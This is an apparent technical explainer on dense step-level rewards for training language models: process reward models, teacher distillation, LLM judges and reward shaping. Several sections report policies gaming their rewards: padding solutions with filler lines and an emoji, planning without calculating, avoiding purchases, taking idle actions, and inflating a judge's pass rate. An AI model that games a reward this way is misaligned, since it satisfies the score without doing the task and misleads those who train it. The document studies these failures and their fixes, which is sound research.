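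FreePRM tries to prevent this with a third option. For each step, the PRM divides its probability between "right", "wrong" and a "buffer" for doubtful cases. If the label is 1, the loss asks for a high value of

p_right + b × p_buffer

and if the label is 0, p_wrong takes the place of p_right. The number b is either 0 or 1, drawn at random, with p_buffer as the probability of a 1. If b were always 1, the PRM could satisfy every label by putting everything in the buffer. The last step has no buffer and counts for more in the loss, because it is the step most closely tied to the outcome.

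The method spends nothing on step labels, yet its PRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, close to the 56.5 from human labels and far above the 28.9 from Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions. EurusPRM, the implicit PRM that Cui and colleagues trained on extra solutions, scored only 31.3. Implicit PRMs may therefore be much better at choosing between finished solutions than at finding mistakes. However, their scores lack a natural cut-off for calling a step wrong, which may put them at a disadvantage on this test.

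FreePRM's results are erratic, however. It scored 49.1 with 20% of the training data, dropped to 41.7 with 40%, and exceeded 49.1 only with all the data, so another full run could easily score well below 53.0. Performance also depends heavily on the weight of the last step. In tests on a fifth of the data, tripling that weight raised the score from 34.3 to 49.1. The paper compared weights on ProcessBench itself, so the choice may partly fit the test. On the two Olympiad-level sets, the final PRM found fewer than 28% of the errors. The experiments covered error-finding and selection, but not the use of the scores as a reward in training.

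### Labels from a model's routing decisions

*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) does without even the outcome labels. It uses mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which contain many small subnetworks, or *experts*, in each of a series of layers. For every token, a router in each layer assigns a probability to each expert and activates only the few with the highest probabilities. If those few hold most of the probability, the choice of experts is clear-cut, which Deng and colleagues treat as a sign of confidence in the reasoning.

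They calculate three numbers for each step: the average probability that goes to the chosen experts (M), the same average over the step's first three tokens (H), and how much the value varies within the step (D). After rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1 within the solution, they combine them:

C = M + H − D

The model computes the router's probabilities anyway, so the labels require no continuations, judge or reference answer. Deng and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, write solutions in several subjects, and obtained about 850,000 labelled steps. They then trained a 7B model, RoCo-PRM, to predict C from the text alone, so it could score solutions written by any model.

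In tests of RoCo-PRM, a model rewrote its solution from the lowest-scoring step onwards, up to three times. RoCo-PRM gave the best or joint best result in all 30 combinations of five models and six benchmarks. Its average lead over the strongest competing PRM was 1.4 to 1.7 points, depending on the model.

The labels are weak evidence of correctness. The correlation between M and the scores of existing PRMs ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. Deng and colleagues also used the routing numbers to tell bad steps from good ones. The numbers ranked a bad step and a good step correctly between 50% and 64% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. Both tests used other PRMs as the standard, and those PRMs also make mistakes.

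One of the paper's examples shows how this could affect training. A short solution counts the legs of two dogs and a chicken, and every line is correct. The opening line, which only announces the count, gets a label of 1.0, while the line about the dogs gets 0.427 and the one about the chicken gets −0.145. Because scores are relative within each solution, even a fully correct solution has a lowest-scoring step. This does little harm when the score only decides where to start rewriting, but as a training reward it would favour announcing a calculation over doing it. Deng and colleagues did not test the score as a training reward.

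### A teacher that scores every token

If a stronger model is available, a developer can skip the reward model altogether. In *on-policy distillation*, the policy (now called the student) writes a rollout, and a stronger model, the teacher, reads it and calculates how probable it would have found each token. The advantage of a token is

A = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

Suppose the student gave the "121" in step 4 a probability of 60%, and the teacher would have given it 1%. The advantage is log(0.01/0.6), or −4.1. A sound token that both models expect gets an advantage close to zero. The advantage is the implicit PRM's log ratio, with a capable teacher in place of the trained scorer and the student in place of the reference model.

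Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from an American AI company, gives an example of these scores. A student model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the phrases that led to the error, but not the wrong final answer, since it followed from the text before it. Step 5 of the pen solution would presumably be treated the same way.

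The teacher scores every token of a rollout in one pass, without generating any text. In the earlier price example, a teacher with 32 billion parameters would take about 82 GPU-seconds per update, which costs 7 cents. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), replacing one frozen 4B model with three, including an 8B one, lengthened each training step only from 868 to 1,043 seconds, which also suggests that scoring takes little time compared with generating the rollouts. Developers can score unfinished rollouts, because the scores don't depend on the final answer. They need access to the teacher's token probabilities, and in the standard method the teacher and student must split text into tokens in the same way.

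The best-known evidence comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving the same 8B model, which scored 55.0% on AIME 2024:

| Further training | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, any of 64 attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0 | 90.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6 | 90.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 | 93.3 |

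At $3 per GPU-hour, distillation costs $5,400 and reinforcement learning costs almost $54,000. The last column suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, while the teacher also helped it with new ones. But the difference in that column is only one problem out of 30.

Thinking Machines reports that on-policy distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute than further training on ready-made solutions would have. Its student had already trained on solutions to 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% with 1.66 × 10^20 operations, about half of them for the teacher. The company did not run the further training on ready-made solutions, but extrapolated from a trend that it would need 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

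- Training the student on those solutions would take 1.5 × 10^21 operations, or 9 times as many.
- Leaving out the teacher's operations, which run efficiently in parallel, gives a saving of about 18 times. The company considers this closer to the ratio in GPU-hours.
- If the developer also has to generate the solutions, that adds 3.4 × 10^21 operations, and the saving is about 30 times.

Reinforcement learning enters this calculation only through a rough judgement that Qwen's run used about as much compute as the extrapolated one. In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines compared reinforcement learning with distillation directly. It trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up with its teacher in under 10 steps. The company estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less compute. That estimate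 omits the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher, so it measures the saving when a model copies a skill that another model has already learned.

### Choosing and checking the teacher

All these savings require a teacher that is better at the task, and a larger model is not always better. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a fixed set of problems with known answers to produce a good small model. It compares training the small model on the problems with GRPO to training a larger model on them first and then distilling it into the small one. It also tests distilling the larger model as released.

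| Student | Measure | Larger model as released | GRPO on the student | Larger model after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8B teacher | MATH | 71.5 | 75.9 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 70B teacher | MATH | 55.4 | 59.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32B teacher | HumanEval (code) | 87.5 | 87.9 | 91.2 |

The order is the same in every row, although the first gap in the code test is well within the margin of error. Sang and colleagues conclude that sparse reward suits a model strong enough to discover good solutions, and that dense teacher scores suit a smaller model learning what the stronger one found. A 14B teacher after GRPO did no better than the 8B one on MATH (78.6), so they recommend the smallest teacher that clearly outperforms the student.

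The scores are also useful only if the student is close enough to the teacher. If the student mostly writes text the teacher would never produce, a few extreme log ratios dominate the update. Sang and colleagues therefore first trained the student on the teacher's own solutions, which added 1.7 points on MATH in the 8B case. After distillation, sparse reward became useful for the student again. GRPO on a held-back half of the problems raised the distilled student's score from 75.4 to 78.5, while the same number of updates on problems it had already seen gave only 75.7.

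The experiments fix the number of labelled problems but not the amount of compute. GRPO on an 8B model takes nearly five times as many operations per token as on a 1.7B model, and distillation adds more. For a developer with plenty of checkable problems and few GPUs, training the small model directly could still be better. A developer who plans to train several small models can train the teacher once and use it for all of them.

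Even a good teacher is sometimes wrong, and the student can learn its mistakes. Thinking Machines calls its reward "unhackable" in the sense that a high score always means the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability, but that behaviour can still be a mistake. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) has the teacher attempt each prompt first and uses its token scores only if the answers pass a reliability test. Otherwise, the student learns from GRPO on that prompt. This raised the average over seven benchmarks by about one point compared with plain distillation, and in one run it added 5.9% to the time per step. *DiffGate* (2026) applies the teacher's scores only to selected rollouts that failed the check. Unlike GRPO, it can learn from a group in which every rollout fails.

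A company training the strongest model in its field has no better model to use as a teacher. One workaround, which *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes as popular, is to use the model as its own teacher. A copy of the student receives the prompt along with the check's result or other feedback, and its token probabilities, which reflect this extra information, serve as scores for the original's tokens.

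## Using an LLM judge to score steps

A developer only has to write a prompt to get step scores from an LLM judge, so a judge is the quickest dense signal to set up. Most of the work is deciding what the judge should check, how much of the rollout it should read in each call, and how to pass its replies to the training code.

### What to ask

CW-GRPO, the method in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trains agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its judge reads the search so far but scores only the latest round. It gives one point if the retrieved documents contain relevant information that earlier rounds had not found, and another if the agent's reasoning follows from what it has read and its query seeks information that is still missing. A round counts as useful only if it earns both points. The prompt also includes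 rules for some difficult cases, such as accepting a reworded version of a failed search but not reliance on a document about a different person with a similar name.

When a rollout succeeds, CW-GRPO divides the credit among only the useful search rounds, where ordinary GRPO would spread it over all of them. If the advantage is +1 and two of four rounds were useful, those two get +2 each and the others get 0. Failed rollouts keep the ordinary GRPO update, because a search may find nothing due to a problem with the search engine.

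This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a set of hard questions from 29.9% to 31.4%. With only one of the two criteria, accuracy was 29.2% or 28.6%, depending on the criterion, and both were below GRPO without a judge. The test has only 400 questions, so the difference between 28.6% and 31.4% is about 11 questions, and another run could easily change the order.

For open-ended work, the right criteria may differ between prompts. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to write 9 to 11 criteria for each medical question, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total. This feedback isn't dense, because the criteria are combined into one score for the whole answer.

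The developer also has to choose whether to show the judge how the rollout ended. A judge given the ending can identify which early move mattered, but it might also mark down every step of a failed attempt. In CW-GRPO, the judge's input stops at the round it is assessing.

### One call or many

An LLM judge gives denser feedback when it returns more separate verdicts, and its cost depends largely on how often it processes the same text.

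| Design | Scores per rollout | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| One call, one grade | 1 | One reading and a short reply |
| One call, a verdict for every step | One per step | The same reading, a longer reply |
| One call per step | One per step | Each call repeats the earlier text, though caching makes this cheaper |
| One call per criterion | 1, combined from several verdicts | One reading per criterion |
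| One verdict, spread over the answer by gradients | One per token | An extra backward pass through the judge |

A judge may become less accurate when it has to read more at once, so the second design may be worse value than it looks. *SeekJudge* reports a test of this on 123 computer-use tasks in which a single screenshot shows whether the agent succeeded. An open 8-billion-parameter judge always received that screenshot. Its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from 68 to 61 as it received more of the other screenshots from the same rollout. Adding noise images of the same size caused no such drop, so the problem was distracting content and not length alone. A stronger model reading text might lose less accuracy, but it's worth trying both designs on a sample before settling on the cheaper one.

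SeekJudge's judge avoids the problem by first reducing each step to a few lines of text. It then reads this summary and inspects individual screenshots when it needs more evidence. For a rollout with 52 images, the judge's largest request has about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 and 80,000 for two earlier judges.

### Turning replies into numbers

CW-GRPO's judge writes an analysis, then gives the two points in JSON. The analysis probably improves the verdict, but it also makes up most of the output. Whatever the format, some replies will be late, malformed or missing verdicts for some steps, so the training code needs a rule for these cases. Recording a missing verdict as 0 would count the step as bad.

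A judge's replies can also be readable but make no difference to training, because every step in a rollout gets the same score. If a judge approves 80% of steps, independently of one another, it will approve every step of a five-step rollout 33% of the time (0.8^5). The feedback on those rollouts is no longer dense, and CW-GRPO reduces to ordinary GRPO. During CW-GRPO's training, the judge withheld credit from only about 14% of the rounds in successful rollouts. If those verdicts were independent, about 64% of successful rollouts with three search rounds would have had all three approved, and the developer would have paid for three calls per rollout that didn't change the update.

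Grades for whole rollouts can also tie, and a group with eight identical grades gives GRPO no training signal, just like a group with eight failures. With a fixed rubric, ties become more common as the policy improves, because more answers meet every criterion. Ding and colleagues therefore reward their rubric writer partly for the standard deviation of the scores its criteria produce.

A finer scale breaks ties, but it can also turn noise into a training signal. If a judge gives half of a group 0.71 and the other half 0.72, the standard deviation is 0.005, and GRPO's formula produces advantages of −1 and +1. The update is as strong as if half the group had failed outright. In a *SeekJudge* experiment with agents that edit presentations, a policy trained on yes/no verdicts for whole rollouts succeeded on 35.9% of test tasks, compared with 33.6% for one trained on continuous scores. Repeated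 runs varied by about two points, so the experiment gives no sign that the finer scale helped.

### Checking the judge on known cases

Before training starts, the developer can test the judge on steps whose quality is already known. For CW-GRPO, a person labelled 97 search rounds, and the researchers revised the prompt until the judge agreed with the labels on 93 of them, or 96%. That figure slightly overstates the judge's reliability. A judge that approved every round would have reached 60% agreement, because 58 of the rounds were useful. The researchers also measured agreement on the same 97 rounds they used to tune the prompt, and all of them came from successful rollouts. A second set, kept aside until the prompt was final, would give a fairer figure.

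Longer tasks are harder to judge. SeekJudge built a test from 5,634 human-labeled steps of computer use, about 500 of them wrong, and deliberately kept cases with unclear outcomes. With two large commercial-scale models, its judge found 43% of the wrong steps, and 49% of the steps it flagged were wrong.

Agreement can also fall during training, as the policy learns what the judge scores highly. *SeekJudge* tracks this by grading every training rollout with both the judge and the benchmark's automatic check. With CUAJudge, an earlier judge, the pass rate rose by 30 points during training according to the judge, but by only 5 according to the check. With SeekJudge's judge, the increases were 14 and 10 points. Automatic checks can also be wrong. In 71 cases where another judge and a set of automatic checks disagreed, a person who didn't know which verdict was which agreed with the judge 48 times.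 Still, a 25-point difference between the two increases is a good reason to stop a run.

### Keeping the training run moving

The time a judge adds to training depends on where it runs and when it can start. The mathematics judge in JURY-RL nearly doubled the length of a training step. CW-GRPO's judge, which ran on its own GPU, increased training time by 33% and GPU-hours by 66%.

EvoRubrics sends its judge calls to an outside provider. Training for 500 steps took 60.5 hours, 1.8 times as long as the 33.9 hours with fixed expert-written rubrics on the same eight GPUs. Judge calls rose from 32 to about 80 per step, and Ding and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to them. But their method also generates the rubrics and updates a second set of weights at each step, so judging doesn't account for all of the increase. Another method in their comparison made only 40 calls per step and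 still took 42.7 hours. Some of its calls write new criteria, which scoring presumably has to wait for, and calls that depend on one another add much more time than calls that run in parallel.

An LLM judge can hide some of its delay by working while the agent waits. An agent that operates a computer spends much of its time waiting for the software to respond, which leaves the GPUs idle. SeekJudge's system uses these gaps to summarise the steps that have already happened, leaving only the final verdict for the end. This cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction, and the whole round from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds. It works only for judging that doesn't depend on later steps.

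### A judge that returns only probabilities

Generating text is the slow and expensive part of judging. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng et al., 2026) avoids it by using a *decision model*, a general model that reads a description of a situation and a batch of yes/no questions, then returns a probability for each question without writing any text. The paper uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI. Although the method is called DM-PRM, Jev is a judge by the definition used here, because nobody trained it to score these tasks. Only its output format is that of a PRM.

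The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, as the policy in two environments. In ALFWorld, a text game, the agent has up to 50 steps to do a household task, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it has up to 15 steps to buy a product that fits a description. After each rollout, the software sends Jev the log of actions and results, including whether the attempt succeeded, and asks whether each step made progress. A request can hold 24 questions, so a 50-step rollout needs three requests.

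The credit c for a step, and the advantage A that training uses, are

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

A = A_GRPO + w × c

Here p is Jev's probability for the step, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over all steps in the task's eight rollouts. The weight w was 1 for ALFWorld. Suppose μ is 0.15 and σ is 0.20. Opening the right fridge might score 0.55 and get a credit of +2, while an action with no effect might score 0.05 and get −0.5. Keeping σ at 0.1 or above limits the harm from near-ties like the one between 0.71 and 0.72.

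Unlike GRPO's advantage, c can differ between steps when every rollout fails. At the start, every rollout failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop. In the nine ALFWorld groups, steps where the agent went somewhere new, or opened or handled an object, made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the top tenth of steps by credit.

After 150 updates, the success rates were as follows (in per cent):

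| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with Jev | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with Jev | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

The gain over GRPO is large, and on ALFWorld it appeared in all three pairs of runs. But GiGPO and GraphGPO also give step-level credit, without any scorer, by comparing rollouts of the same task that pass through the same state. In familiar rooms, adding Jev to GRPO gains 24 points, while GiGPO alone gains 20. Adding Jev to GraphGPO, the stronger of the two, gains about five points on ALFWorld and two on WebShop, though the ALFWorld figure for plain GraphGPO comes from a single run. Rollouts often return to the same state in a text game with a few rooms, but hardly ever in free-form reasoning. Jev might therefore be more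 valuable where GiGPO and GraphGPO have no shared states to compare, but these experiments don't test that.

In the standard version of WebShop, 91% of the evaluation goals also appear in training. When Fan and colleagues kept the test goals out of training, the gain in success rate was 8 points (from 69.2% to 77.0%) instead of 13, based on one run of each method.

### What the decision model costs

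Jev's fees were $18 to $20 for each ALFWorld run. Scoring took 7 to 13 seconds per update, less than 2% of the training time. On one machine, the runs with Jev took 59.9 hours, compared with 69.9 without it, because an agent that succeeds earlier generates fewer steps.

Fan and colleagues also compared prices on four benchmarks for locating errors. Jev cost $0.06–0.73 per 1,000 items, where an item is a whole task with all its steps. Claude Sonnet 5, a large general model from Anthropic, cost $10.7–27.2, although it had to name only the earliest wrong step while Jev scored every step. The comparison covers price and speed but not accuracy, and the researchers did not train a policy on an LLM judge's scores in the paper.

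A small general model would be closer to Jev in price. Scoring 1,000 ALFWorld steps with Jev costs about $0.04. In the earlier price example, the small judge costs about $0.025 per 1,000 steps with one call per rollout, or $0.14 with a cached call for each step. The comparison is inexact because ALFWorld's log leaves out the policy's reasoning and its steps are probably shorter than the 200 tokens in the example. But a developer who already has access to a cheap general model shouldn't expect a decision model to cut costs a hundredfold. Better reasons to switch would be speed, not having to parse text, or more accurate scores, if a test on known cases shows them.

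### How good scores taught bad habits

The formula that worked on ALFWorld taught the WebShop agent to browse rather than buy. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so Jev rightly gave purchases a low score, averaging 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 for all steps. Credit was measured against that overall mean, so searches received positive credit and purchases received negative credit. In a pilot run, episodes ending in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 in three updates, although the agent can't succeed without buying something.

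Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with others of its kind. If σ is 0.20, a purchase that scores 0.90 gets (0.90 − 0.08)/0.20 = +4.1, and one that scores 0.04 gets −0.2. The credits for each kind of action add up to zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages buying as such. They also lowered w to 0.3, because at w = 1 the agent learned to put off buying. A developer can spot the problem before the first update by averaging the scores for each kind of action. If the actions that complete a task score below the overall mean, a single baseline will discourage them.

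Fan and colleagues also replaced Jev with a simple rule that gave a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The policy soon stopped taking such useless steps, but it started looking around and checking its inventory instead, since these actions always produce a result and so satisfy the rule. After 60 updates it succeeded in 11% of familiar-room episodes, against 37% for plain GRPO and 72% with Jev, in one run of each. Jev scored idle actions near zero, and under its training they fell from 23% of steps to 3%. Verma's points for running commands failed in much the same way as the simple rule.

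Unlike the rule, Jev takes the task into account, but getting it to do so took some work. WebShop gives no message when an agent clicks on something that isn't there, so the researchers added notes to the log to mark clicks that did nothing. They also shortened pages so that product titles would fit, and tried four wordings of the question on scripted episodes with known answers. On ALFWorld, they kept their first wording after checking it on 240 rollouts that mixed expert and random moves. Jev's scores averaged 0.92 for picking up an object named in the task and 0.07 for picking up any other. Scripted and mixed rollouts like these make it easier to calibrate a judge because nobody has to label the steps by hand.

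The paper's title overstates its evidence, which comes from two benchmarks and one policy with 1.5 billion parameters. Jev is also a closed model, so nobody outside the company can check whether its training data included these benchmarks, and the company could change or withdraw the model. If Jev can't be reached, the run waits and then stops, because continuing without its credit would turn the method back into GRPO without warning.

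### Spreading one verdict over the tokens

A judge that gives a single verdict can still provide dense feedback if the developer has access to its weights. The method of Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, estimates how much each token in an answer influenced the verdict. The judge reads the answer along with one criterion and replies "True" or "False". The software then works backwards through the judge to find how the log-probability of that reply would change with small changes to each token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The influence of token t is

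b_t = g_t · e_t

where e_t is the embedding and g_t is the gradient with respect to it. This is a rough estimate of how much log-probability the verdict would lose if zeros replaced the embedding. A softmax function turns the influences into positive shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the criterion's points. Suppose a criterion is worth 5 points for advising the patient to see a doctor, and the second of three sentences does so. If the tokens in the three sentences have total shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the sentences receive 0.5, 4 and 0.5 points.

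On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 after GRPO with whole-answer scores and 44.5 with spread-out scores. On two medical benchmarks, GRPO needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as many updates as this method to reach the same score. The saving in time must be smaller, because every criterion the answer meets requires a backward pass. By the operation counts used earlier, tracing the gradient back to the embeddings roughly doubles the judge's arithmetic. The judge can be small. These results used a frozen copy of the untrained policy, and replacing it with a 30-billion-parameter model raised the HealthBench score only to 45.9.

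However, a passage's influence on the verdict is not the same as its merit, because a phrase that merely sounds authoritative may sway the judge as much as correct advice does. The method distributes points only from criteria that the answer meets, so it can penalize a passage only if a criterion with negative points describes the fault. Each token is also credited with the rewards of all later tokens, so in an answer with only positive rewards, the opening words get the most credit however ordinary they are.

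### When prompting is not enough

If a prompted judge misses too many errors, the developer can train it. It then becomes a PRM by the definitions used here, but it still writes out its reasoning. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains such a judge with reinforcement learning. The judge reads the problem, the solution so far and one new step, reasons about the step and gives a verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches a Monte Carlo label and 0 otherwise.

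They changed both the steps and the labels. Splitting at line breaks often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it, so they taught the policy to divide its solutions into longer steps that each serve one purpose. This also leaves fewer steps to label. The usual hard label is the same for a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. One of their alternatives divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it. In the pen problem's Monte Carlo counts, seven of eight continuations succeeded before the bad multiplication and one of eight succeeded after it. The ratio is 0.14, which any reasonable cut-off would mark as wrong, but the usual rule accepted the step.

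Under the usual rule, about 70% of the labels for one policy were positive, so a judge could earn most of the reward by approving every step. Xiong and colleagues therefore discarded positive examples until the two classes were equal. They report that the trained judge finds errors more accurately than PRMs trained as classifiers. The method also takes a lot of compute, both to produce the Monte Carlo labels once and to generate the judge's text every time it scores a step. If the judge wrote 200 tokens about each of the 20 steps in a 4,000-token rollout, its output would be as long as the rollout.

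SeekJudge also trains its judge, a 9-billion-parameter model that learned from the outputs of larger models in about 41 hours on eight GPUs. Policies trained with this judge as the reward beat those trained on the benchmark's own automatic checks by an average of 3.3 points on test tasks. In those runs, each rollout received a single reward that included the average of its step scores. Adding a separate score for each step produced results ranging from 10.0 points worse to 10.3 points better across six settings. The average fell by 3.4 points for one policy model and barely changed for the other. The step verdicts may have been too unreliable for this use, since on the human-labelled test the judge found only a third of the wrong steps, and more than half of the steps it flagged were correct.

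## Turning step scores into updates without rewarding the wrong behaviour

Step scores can damage training even when the scorer is right about every step. The training code has to combine the scores into credit, and most reinforcement learning algorithms add them up.

### How extra steps earn extra reward

The standard method credits an action with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow it. This makes sense in a game where the aim is to collect points. But a PRM's score of 0.95 only means that a step is probably correct, and having more correct steps doesn't make a solution better.

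In the pen problem, a correct five-step solution might score 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.97, for a total of 4.86. The solution with the bad multiplication totals 3.02, so the correct one still scores higher. But if the policy inserts ten harmless lines before the mistake, such as "Each box holds 8 pens", and the PRM gives each of them 0.95, the wrong solution grows to 15 steps and its total rises to 12.52. Adding an outcome reward of 1 for the right answer would bring the correct solution to only 5.86, and an outcome reward of 5 would bring it to 9.86, which is still lower than the wrong solution's total.

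Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used those weights, 5 for the outcome and 1 for each step score, to train the small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. Before this training, the model solved 24.9% of MATH test problems, and training on the outcome alone raised this to 30.6%. With the PRM's scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the data. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained policy wrote steps like "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), then carried on with single words and an emoji until its total reached 146. The PRM gave the late filler low scores, such as 0.13 for "Step nothing", but these were still above zero, so every extra line increased the total.

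Negative scores for bad steps remove that incentive but create another. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a PRM that gives such scores. One rollout has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Before any baseline is subtracted, summing the scores gives the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the first wrong step −1.07. The policy learned to plan without calculating. Training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average over five benchmarks was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. Adding an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

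Averaging the scores puts the correct pen solution first, at 0.97, but padding still lifts the wrong one from 0.60 to 0.83, so a policy that can't find the answer gains by padding. A fixed penalty per step fails whenever a filler step scores more than the penalty. Gao and colleagues tried both methods on artificially padded solutions and found that either could rank a padded solution above the original. Standardising the scores, as DeepSeekMath did, only delayed the damage. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five.

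### Rewards that cancel out

Reinforcement learning had this problem long before language models. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the standard solution, describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's small numerical version, each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. Going one place forward and one back then earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect reward forever without reaching the goal.

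The solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They assign a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s, and add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is 1, or slightly less to make later rewards count a little less. If the potential rises by 3 with each place nearer the goal, moving back loses the 3 that moving forward earned, and the round trip again totals −2.

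To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, set γ to 1 and add up the extra rewards over a whole solution:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As with the advantages in the pen problem, everything between the first value and the last cancels. If the potential of a finished solution is always 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. Every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. With γ below 1, the intermediate terms of the discounted sum also cancel.

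With the success forecasts from the pen problem as potentials, and invented ones for a correct solution, the extra rewards are:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.75 | −0.10 | −0.80 |
| Right | 0 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.95 | −0.80 |

The correct solution receives a large deduction at the end, but the outcome check adds 1 at the same point. Adding ten lines of filler would leave both totals at −0.80.

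Raw step scores lack this protection, because nothing later subtracts the 0.95 that a filler line received. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy without further assumptions about the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a bonus the policy can collect only once may change which solution it prefers.

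A developer can use arbitrary scores without changing which policy is optimal by treating them as potentials and rewarding only the change in potential Φ from one step to the next. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends this for LLM judges because the guarantee holds however bad the judge's scores are. It also advises monitoring malformed or out-of-range replies, because the guarantee lapses if they exceed about 1%. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the potential may change during training, so the developer can retrain the scorer. However, the final potential must be set to zero. If the code uses the scorer's score for the finished solution instead, the shaping rewards add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the policy gains by ending in whatever way the scorer overrates.

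This safety limits how much the extra rewards can influence training. If the code adds them into one total per rollout and passes it to GRPO, they contribute the same amount to every rollout of a prompt, so subtracting the group's mean removes them. They have an effect only if each step gets credit for the rewards that follow it. The extra rewards from a given step onwards add up to minus the potential just before that step, so they act as a baseline, like the one PPO's value model supplies. A good baseline makes updates less noisy and can speed up learning a great deal, but it doesn't make the policy prefer one correct solution to another.

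Practical systems also depart from the theorem. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, applies its potential differences to whole rollouts and normalises them with GRPO, so it claims only a "soundness argument". *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the guarantee for software that controls agents, but then sets every potential to zero and trains on the outcome.

### Progress measured with another model

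Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, looked for step scores that do change what the policy learns. They also reward a step for the change it makes in the chance of success, but they measure that chance for a different model, the *prover*. The question is how much more often the prover would reach the right answer if it took over after the step than if it took over before. The credit is

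credit = Q(policy) + α × A(prover)

where Q(policy) is the policy's own chance of success after the step, A(prover) is the change in the prover's chance, and α is a weight. The policy's own progress would add nothing here. It equals Q(policy) minus a baseline, so on average it pushes the policy in the direction that the outcome reward already does.

The prover has to be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover can solve the problem even after a useless step, and a very weak one fails even after a good step, so in both cases a step hardly changes its chance of success. One convenient prover is the policy itself, given K attempts and needing only one to succeed. If the policy's chance from some point is p, this prover's chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises p from 0.10 to 0.20. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.25.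 With K = 32, it rises from 0.966 to 0.999, and the step looks almost worthless.

Setlur and colleagues trained a verifier to predict the prover's progress, then used it as a dense reward for Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They report five to six times the sample efficiency of training on outcome rewards alone and over 7% higher accuracy. The 2B model was the best prover for both policies. Both policies soon outperformed this prover, and the researchers never updated the verifier, but the gains lasted. One likely reason is that a useful step in a failed rollout can still get positive credit.

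The efficiency figure counts training iterations and leaves out the continuations needed to train the verifier.

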